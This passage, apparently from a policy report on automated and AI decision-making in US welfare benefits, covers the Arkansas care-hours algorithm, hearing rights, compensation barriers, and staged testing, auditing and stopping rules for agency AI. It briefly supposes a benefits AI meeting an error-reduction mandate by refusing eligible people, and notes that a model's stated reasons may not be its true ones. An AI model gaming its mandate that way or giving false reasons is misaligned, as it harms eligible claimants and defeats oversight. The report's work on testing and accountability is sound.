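The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because no agency tells someone that her income is too high and then approves her. Real notices contain subtler errors, such as counting the wrong month's wages or overlooking an exemption. The same model translated both the law and the explanation, so it could misread a rule the same way in both, and the solver would not detect the error. The check also needs a complete set of written rules. It could have caught the Arkansas errors only if the state's rules had set out the whole formula, and the state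 had left out that kind of detail.

### The right to a hearing

The duty to correct a wrong decision has the strongest legal basis. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while she waits. The state must tell her its reasons in advance. She can present her case in person and question witnesses against her, and an impartial official must base the decision on the evidence from the hearing.

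The court loosened this rule for other benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Judges now weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. A state must give at least ten days' notice before cutting Medicaid benefits. If the person appeals in time, the state must continue the benefits until after the hearing.

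Arkansas broke this rule with its next system. In 2019 it replaced RUGs with another algorithmic assessment, and about 30% of previously eligible people no longer qualified. Three of those who lost help sued, alleging that the state's computers were programmed to cut services within ten days of a notice, even if the person had appealed. All three had asked to keep their services and went without them for two to three months. The state conceded this but called it a mistake.

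### Why appeals miss errors in the code

A hearing works well for a mistake in one person's file and badly for a mistake in software. Suppose a coding error wrongly cuts the hours of N people, a share a of them appeal, and a share w of the appeals succeed. The number left with the wrong result is

N × (1 − a × w).

If the error affects 500 people, 5% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, then 15 people get their hours back and 485 don't. Doubling the appeal rate would still leave 470 people without their hours. The 15 successful appeals may go to different hearing officers, among hundreds of unrelated cases, so nobody notices what they have in common.

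A 60% success rate on appeal is optimistic if hearing officers don't question the formula. According to Eppink, Idaho officials who heard appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result. De Liban counted 196 appeals in Arkansas, of which nine succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds.

People who don't appeal may not know that anything is wrong. After Arkansas officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object, although the agency had not known about the error before the appeal deadline passed. Gules-Guctas (2023), in *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, found that claimants tend to see an automated decision as an anomaly that doesn't fit their past experience, and that getting it corrected depends on their persistence. Persistence is hard for someone who has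 just lost the help she needs to get out of bed. Appealing can also be a financial risk. The man in San Diego kept his food benefits while he waited for his hearing, but acknowledged that he might have to pay them back if he lost.

A legal challenge to the rule itself can help everyone the rule affects. The Arkansas plaintiffs could bring one because the state's highest court did not make them finish the agency's own appeals first. Such challenges suit the way these systems usually fail. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 court dockets on disability, unemployment and food benefits and traced wrong outcomes to the step where someone turns the law into code. An agency could also correct these errors without a lawsuit if, whenever a hearing officer reversed a decision because of the software, staff found and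 reopened every other file with the same feature.

Federal courts have recently made some challenges harder. In April 2024 Nebraska told Gillian Filyaw that her income was too high for Medicaid. The notice did not clearly explain why, according to *From “Past” to Present* (2025) by the Liberty Justice Center, which supported her in court. She sued, but ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim* reports that the Eighth Circuit threw out the case in August 2025. The court saw no continuing violation to stop because her coverage had already ended. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Filyaw v. Corsi*.

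The same appeals court had let the Arkansas case continue in 2022 because the state reassessed people every year and could easily repeat the harm. Nebraska also stressed that Filyaw had not claimed she still qualified, so someone who does qualify might fare better. Even so, the ruling means a person who gets a bad notice should act before her coverage ends, although the bad notice makes her less likely to do so.

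### Why claimants seldom get compensation

Getting a benefit back does not make up for months without it. Ginger Elder, one of the Arkansas plaintiffs, had her care restored, but the plaintiffs argued in *Elder v. Putnam* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2021) that this did not cover the costs of the care and treatment she had missed.

**Wrong advice.** Between private parties, a court can sometimes hold someone to a statement that another person relied on, but this rule, called estoppel, almost never applies against the US government. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a mother that she didn't qualify for a benefit, so she did not apply. The Supreme Court refused to award her the payments she had missed. Ho and colleagues give the two main justifications for not applying estoppel to the government. This protects public money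 from officials' mistakes, and it stops courts from spending money that Congress has not approved. One appeals court made an exception in 1997 for a taxpayer whom the tax authority had misled for a decade, but other courts have hardly ever followed it. The man in San Diego also testified that he'd been told his unemployment benefits would not count as income. They did count, and the judge ruled for the county.

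A private company, by contrast, can be held liable for its chatbot's bad advice. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If a state's chatbot gave equally bad advice about Medicaid, the state would probably owe nothing, so it has less reason to test the chatbot properly.

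US states generally can't be sued for money in federal court without their consent. Claimants can ask for an order to stop a continuing violation, or sue officials personally, but officials have qualified immunity unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. De Liban's team overcame that defense at an early stage in Arkansas. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, says the team had warned the state more than 20 times that it was cutting people off before they could appeal. The team then sued six officials by name, and the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss the claims. The state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and a promise to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

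The court relied partly on the 2016 ruling about RUGs, which had established that people were entitled to a proper notice. Qualified immunity therefore disadvantages the first people harmed by a new kind of system, because no earlier case has established their rights. With AI agents, that could be many people. Michigan's and Australia's large payouts over automated debts came years later, through class actions.

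**Suppliers.** The company that built the software owes its contractual duties to the agency, and contracts often limit its liability. A claimant is not a party to the contract and can rarely enforce it. She could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, and many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. A contractor that followed the government's lawful instructions may also share some of the government's immunity. All of these rules have exceptions, but few people who have just lost a benefit can afford to argue for one in court.

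Any money a supplier pays usually goes to its customer, not to claimants. When IBM lost its long court case with Indiana, the state collected the damages. Deloitte has run Michigan's Medicaid eligibility system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Michigan denied Medicaid to a disabled woman named Noon because of what her lawyer called an IT error, and she needed a lawyer to overturn the denial. When an agency buys software, it could narrow this gap by requiring the supplier to cover claimants' losses from its errors.

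### Who has to repair the system

Replacing faulty software may not be enough. Arkansas's legislature told the agency to get rid of RUGs, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, but the next system brought new cuts and a new lawsuit. In the 2023 settlement, the state agreed to fix its appeals process, give better reasons for cuts and track key statistics.

Some of the harshness people experienced from the algorithm was also a policy choice. RUGs assigned each person to a category, but officials decided how many hours each category received. Even without coding errors, the system could have given Dobbs too little help to live at home. An engineer can answer for a missing diagnosis, but the agency's leaders and the legislature that funds them are responsible for the number of hours. Under full delegation, they could more easily present both the coding errors and the hours as technical matters.

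### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to take over with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public discussion treated these as the full explanation.

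If a caseworker has two minutes to approve an AI's denial and the denial is wrong, her signature is on it, although other people chose the software, the deadline and her caseload. Blaming her is more unfair the fewer decisions she controls.

Others would say that the law can always make a named official responsible. Ministers and agency heads have long answered for thousands of decisions they never saw. The Eighth Circuit applied a similar idea in the Arkansas case, ruling that a supervisor could be liable for helping to create, apply or interpret an unconstitutional policy, depending on how much authority he had over it. By that standard, even under full delegation, a legislature could make an agency's director answerable for every decision its AI makes.

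This is right as a matter of law, but naming someone helps only if that person has the power to prevent the harm. A director who can't inspect the software, pay for tests or switch it off would be another crumple zone, blamed for errors she couldn't prevent. Naming her also doesn't compensate anyone unless the agency has to pay. In Arkansas and Idaho, however, the people closest to the decision mostly escaped blame by pointing to the computer or to one another. For benefits agencies, having nobody who can answer seems at least as dangerous as blaming the wrong person, and a director with real control over the system would be a good remedy for both.

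### What administrative law suggests

Legislatures have long given power to expert agencies that know more than legislators do and may pursue their own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that the law developed to control those agencies offers lessons for delegating to AI. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. It concerns the regulation of AI, not benefits, and some of its lessons apply better than others to a benefits agency.

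The practice of limiting an agency's mandate also suits AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. An instruction to reduce payment errors would be a poor mandate for a benefits AI, because the AI could satisfy it by refusing eligible people. A better mandate would list the decisions the AI may make and state how many wrongful denials officials will tolerate.

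The duty to give reasons is harder to transfer. Agencies must give their true reasons and may not invent a justification afterwards, but nobody can yet be sure that a model's stated reason is the true one. Caputo hopes that studying models' inner workings and monitoring their written reasoning will eventually reveal more about an AI's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. For now, an agency can require every adverse decision to rest on recorded facts and a published rule, so that someone else can reproduce the result from the same file.

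Courts often lack the expertise to judge an agency's conclusion, so they check whether the agency considered all the evidence and followed the required steps. The same checks could work for AI, but courts only see the cases that reach them, so a review of a benefits AI would also have to include people who never appealed.

Caputo also recommends public participation. If Arkansas had properly described its plan in advance, nurses and disabled people could have asked how it handled diabetes or an amputated foot before anyone lost hours of care.

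Caputo's lessons depend on a legislature's ability to take back the power it gives an agency, though revocation is not itself one of them. An agency can formally revoke an AI's authority in the same way, but in practice it also needs people who can do the work. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, point out that agencies hold so much delegated power because of their expertise. An agency that can neither explain its software nor manage without it no longer has the expertise that justified its power.

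## How an agency can test and limit what it hands over

Disabled people in Arkansas had to go to court before anyone properly checked the software that cut their care. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should check such systems themselves, before adopting them and while using them. They also think the constitutional right to due process already implies this duty, an idea they call "evaluation as due process".

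### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

The argument rests on the test that courts have used since *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Eldridge was a disabled worker whose Social Security benefits the government had stopped after reviewing written evidence. He argued that it should have given him a hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- **The person's interest.** Disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so the court thought Eldridge was probably less exposed than someone on welfare, although he could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing.
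- **The risk of error, and how much another safeguard would reduce it.** These decisions rest mainly on doctors' reports, which the court considered reliable, so it expected a hearing to add little.
- **The burden on the government.** Extra hearings cost money, and so does paying ineligible people while they wait for one.

Eldridge lost the case. A dissenting justice pointed out that the Eldridge family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

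The court had poor evidence on the second factor. The parties offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The highest rate covered only people who had appealed after an initial reconsideration. Across all denials, the rate was 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals made at reconsideration. As with appeals in Medicare Advantage, none of these was an error rate. The court remarked that "bare statistics" rarely measure fairness well, and relied mostly on its own view of medical reports.

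A judge can't do the same with a new AI system, which has no comparable record. Suppose an agency lets AI end 100,000 people's benefits and 6% of those decisions are wrong. Having a caseworker check each one would cost $40 a case, or $4 million. If the check lowers the error rate to 4%, it prevents 2,000 wrongful terminations at a cost of $2,000 each. If it lowers the rate only to 5.9%, it prevents 100, at a cost of $40,000 each. The check is probably worth the money in the first case and probably not in the second, but the agency can't tell which case it is in unless it measures how much the check lowers the error rate.

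The agency also needs to know its staff's error rate. A system with a 6% error rate would do much better than caseworkers who get 17% wrong, but worse than caseworkers who get 3% wrong. A court has already demanded figures from an agency that relied on people, when a federal judge in 2024 ordered Missouri's SNAP office to report its telephone waiting times and the share of denials caused by missed interviews. The office was so short of staff that applicants couldn't get an interview and then lost benefits for not having had one.

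Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no current law expressly requires agencies to compare AI with their staff, and that courts are reluctant to tell agencies which studies to do, so a court could reject their legal argument. The practical argument is stronger, because an agency that hasn't measured its errors can't show that a new system is an improvement.

### Objections to relying on measurement

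Even an accurate agency owes each person a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Mathews* that the government must offer some form of hearing before anyone finally loses a benefit, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* it required one before welfare payments stop. A low measured error rate could still weaken a claimant's position, because judges consider the risk of error across "the generality of cases". An agency with a rate of 1% could argue that a hearing before it stops payment would add little. To answer this, a claimant whose group has a rate of 20% would need separate figures for that group. Ho and colleagues don't propose replacing hearings, and they want agencies to measure more than accuracy, including whether people understand the process.

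Another objection is that testing only AI favours the existing system, however bad it is. To address this, Ho and colleagues would allow small pilots without extensive testing beforehand, and let an agency that has never measured its staff's performance do so during the pilot. That removes much of the unfairness, but measuring both staff and AI costs more than measuring AI alone, and Congress has often required evaluations without paying for them.

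Agencies may also measure what is easy to measure or what makes them look good. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tried to do this with its telephone line, and outside auditors stopped it.

### Forty years of checking a telephone line

The IRS began answering taxpayers' questions by telephone in 1974. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later tested the service by calling anonymously and asking questions it knew the answers to. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1987) reports that 21% of the answers in 1,574 calls were wrong. The following year the figure was 38%, according to GAO's *The 1988 Tax Return Filing Season and IRS' Fiscal Year 1989 Budget* (1988). The auditors were also improving their questions, which may explain part of the increase.

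The IRS disputed the auditors' methods and made 15,000 test calls of its own. It found that 72.1% of answers were right, compared with the auditors' 62%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *But Agency's 'Assisters' Could Use Some Help*. It then set up a permanent survey. In March 1989 it announced an error rate of 30.8%, but GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989) notes that this covered only 29 of the 62 test questions. The IRS also wanted to count many incomplete and potentially misleading answers as correct. The error rate for the whole season was 37.2%, a figure GAO confirmed in *IRS' Test Call Survey* after monitoring a random sample of the calls.

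GAO's *Tax Administration* (1991) reports that the share of correct answers then rose from 77% to 84% in a year, and GAO's *Tax Administration* (2008) reports that it had reached 90.3% by 2008. The share of wrong answers fell from 38% in 1988 to about 10% twenty years later. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the methods changed, and we can't tell from these figures how much of it was due to the measurements. But the figures show that a large agency can measure the quality of its advice for decades, even when the results are embarrassing.

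The accuracy rate missed a different failure. In 1987, callers placed on hold waited 55 seconds on average. The average wait was 4.6 minutes in 2007 and 8.6 minutes in 2008, when questions about stimulus payments more than doubled the number of calls. The share of callers who reached a person, among those who wanted to, fell from 80.9% to 56.7%. Multiplying that share by the accuracy rate for tax questions gives a rough estimate of how many got a correct answer:

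2007: 0.809 × 0.907 ≈ 73%

2008: 0.567 × 0.903 ≈ 51%

The service had become much less useful, although its accuracy had hardly changed. An agency that reports only the accuracy of its chatbot or phone agent could miss the same problem.

In 1989 the IRS also piloted an "expert system" on this line that guided staff through the questions to ask a taxpayer. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but auditors found that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused to fund the project without further testing.

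State unemployment agencies have no comparable national system for checking their telephone advice. Ho and colleagues cite researchers who made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021 and reached a person on fewer than 40% of their calls to unemployment agencies.

### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an AI system decides 300 test cases without a single error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that is

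0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A system that makes 10,000 wrong decisions in a million still has about a 5% chance of passing the test without an error. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, the true error rate after n correct decisions in a row could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the agency would need 3,000 cases without an error.

Nevada's officials say they ran "dozens of tests" before signing a $1 million contract with Google for a tool that recommends decisions in unemployment appeals. Even if the tool got 60 out of 60 tests right, its true error rate could still be 5%. Officials say a person reviews every recommendation. This makes a small test less dangerous, but it doesn't make the test a better measure of how often the tool is wrong.

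A random sample says even less about denials and small groups. Suppose 10% of an agency's decisions are denials, and 2% of its claims involve a child who lives in two homes. A sample of 300 would typically contain:

| Type of case | Cases in the sample | Highest likely error rate if the test finds no errors |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 300 | 1% |
| Denials | 30 | 9.5% |
| Children living in two homes | 6 | 39% |

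To be as sure about the children as about claims overall, the agency needs 300 of their cases. A random sample would need 15,000 claims to include that many, so it makes more sense to search the files for the children's cases.

An average can also hide a high error rate that the test has found. If a tenth of a system's decisions are denials, and it gets 0.5% of approvals wrong, its overall error rate is only about 2.5% even when it wrongly refuses one in five of the people it turns away.

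The sample size needed to measure accuracy depends very little on how many decisions the agency makes. IRS staff answered 27 million calls in the first half of 2008, and the estimate of their accuracy had a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points at 90% confidence. A simple random sample of about 2,900 calls would give the same margin. A large agency therefore can't reasonably say that it makes too many decisions to check their accuracy.

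### From past cases to wider use

Magesh and colleagues recommend introducing AI gradually, because even a careful trial can't predict everything that will happen in normal use. An agency could do this in five stages. Before each stage, officials should write down which results would make them stop, since it is hard to judge a system strictly once they have announced its launch.

The first test uses past cases the system did not see in training. Experts decide each case again, because the original decisions contain errors too. The agency then counts wrong denials and wrong approvals separately, and checks whether the system flags cases that lack enough evidence to decide. If the system denies more eligible people than staff did, overall or in an important group, the rollout should stop. Passing this test isn't enough, because an old file contains only the evidence a caseworker thought to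 request.

Next, the system runs beside staff on new claims. It records a decision for each claim, but caseworkers don't see it and nobody acts on it. This exposes the system to blurry documents and out-of-date records. To find out whether the system or the staff make fewer errors on yes-or-no decisions, experts only need to review the claims where the two disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 600 of 10,000 claims, and experts find that the system was right on 350 and the staff on 250, the system has made 100 fewer errors. The experts still need to check a sample of the agreements to find out how many errors the two share. The agency should stop if the system's denials are less accurate than the staff's, or if its accuracy is much worse than on past cases.

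The third stage is a randomized trial, in which staff handle randomly chosen claims with the system and the rest without it. Colorado's tool looked better than the agency's past work, but a trial showed no clear advantage for adjudicators who used it. The agency should measure wrong decisions, the time until payment and the number of people who give up. If staff get 17% of adverse decisions wrong and officials hope the system will reduce this to 12%, the trial needs about 775 adverse decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agency should stop if more eligible people go without benefits, or if a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile improvement shows none. A successful assistive tool can remain at this stage permanently.

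If the trial goes well, the agency can let the system approve clear claims on its own while caseworkers decide the rest. Staff check a random sample of approvals after payment, the kind of check that Wisconsin's auditors recommended. They also track how long the other claimants wait. The agency should stop automatic approvals if the error rate exceeds the limit officials set in advance, if fraudsters have learned what gets through, or if the other claimants wait longer than before.

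The last stage is wider use, including denials and other adverse decisions where the law allows them. Suppose officials will accept errors in at most 5% of automatic denials. Each month, experts check a random sample of 200, and the agency suspends automatic denials if they find 16 or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the agency will suspend them by chance in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the rate has risen to 10%, the audit will lead to a suspension in about 86% of months.

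An audit takes time, so the agency should also limit how much harm the system can do before the results arrive. If a faulty update made 25% of denials wrong, and the system issued 1,000 denials a day, it would issue 3,500 wrong denials if nobody noticed for 14 days. With a limit of 100 automatic denials a day, and caseworkers deciding the rest, the system would issue 350. After any change to the model or the rules, the agency should repeat the past-case test before the new version decides any cases.

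### What an agency needs to take the work back

These stopping rules are useless if the agency can't run the service without the system. Ho and colleagues want contracts to give agencies the right to export their data in a format that other systems can read. They also suggest giving several suppliers small trial contracts and comparing their systems before awarding a larger one, and negotiating refunds if a system performs much worse than it did in testing. To take the work back, an agency would also need:

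- the eligibility rules and the instructions given to the AI, in a form its own staff can read and change
- a log of every decision, with the evidence, the version of the rules and the version of the model, so that staff can find everyone affected by a mistake
- the ability to switch off one function, such as denials, and leave the others running
- enough trained staff to decide urgent claims
- a manual procedure that staff have rehearsed

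A rehearsal shows whether the agency has enough staff to work without the system. An agency with 100,000 claims a year receives about 400 each working day. If a caseworker can decide eight a day, the agency needs 50 caseworkers to replace the system. With 20, the backlog grows by 240 claims a day and reaches 2,400 after two working weeks. The agency can reduce the harm by continuing existing benefits during an outage and deciding claims from people with no income first. This will cause some overpayments, but current recipients won't lose food or medicine because of the outage.

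Keeping these caseworkers in reserve is expensive, but the agency could have them carry out the monthly audits and decide a random 5% of ordinary claims without AI. That is 5,000 claims a year, or one per working day for each of the 20 caseworkers. Deciding these claims would keep them in practice and give the agency an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the system's.

### What federal rules require

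In 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memos with rules for federal agencies on using and buying AI. The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people. A system that decides benefits would normally qualify. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, monitor it afterwards, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memo on buying AI tells agencies to test products themselves, on government systems where possible, and to include a right to monitor them in the contract. It also encourages agencies to require a supplier to restore the previous version if an update performs badly.

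These rules largely overlap with the five stages, but Ho and colleagues note that the purchasing memo doesn't require a comparison with human staff, provides no money for evaluation, and may not outlast the current administration. The memos also don't bind the state agencies that run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance.

An earlier federal plan, from the health department (HHS, 2024), did address the states. It called for regular evaluation to detect unjust denials and warned against relying too heavily on suppliers. But its recommendations were voluntary, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order behind them. Some states have their own rules. New York considers it unacceptable to use AI without thorough testing. California requires a review after large technology contracts, but staff only have to tick yes or no on a form to questions such as whether the work was on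 time and within budget.

Federal penalties could discourage states from measuring the errors that hurt claimants most. Stanford Health Policy reports that from 2029, states will face penalties if their Medicaid eligibility error rate exceeds 3%, but that the rate will count only ineligible people who remain enrolled. A state could test its AI, find that it wrongly ends coverage for 10% of eligible people, and owe no penalty for failing to fix it.
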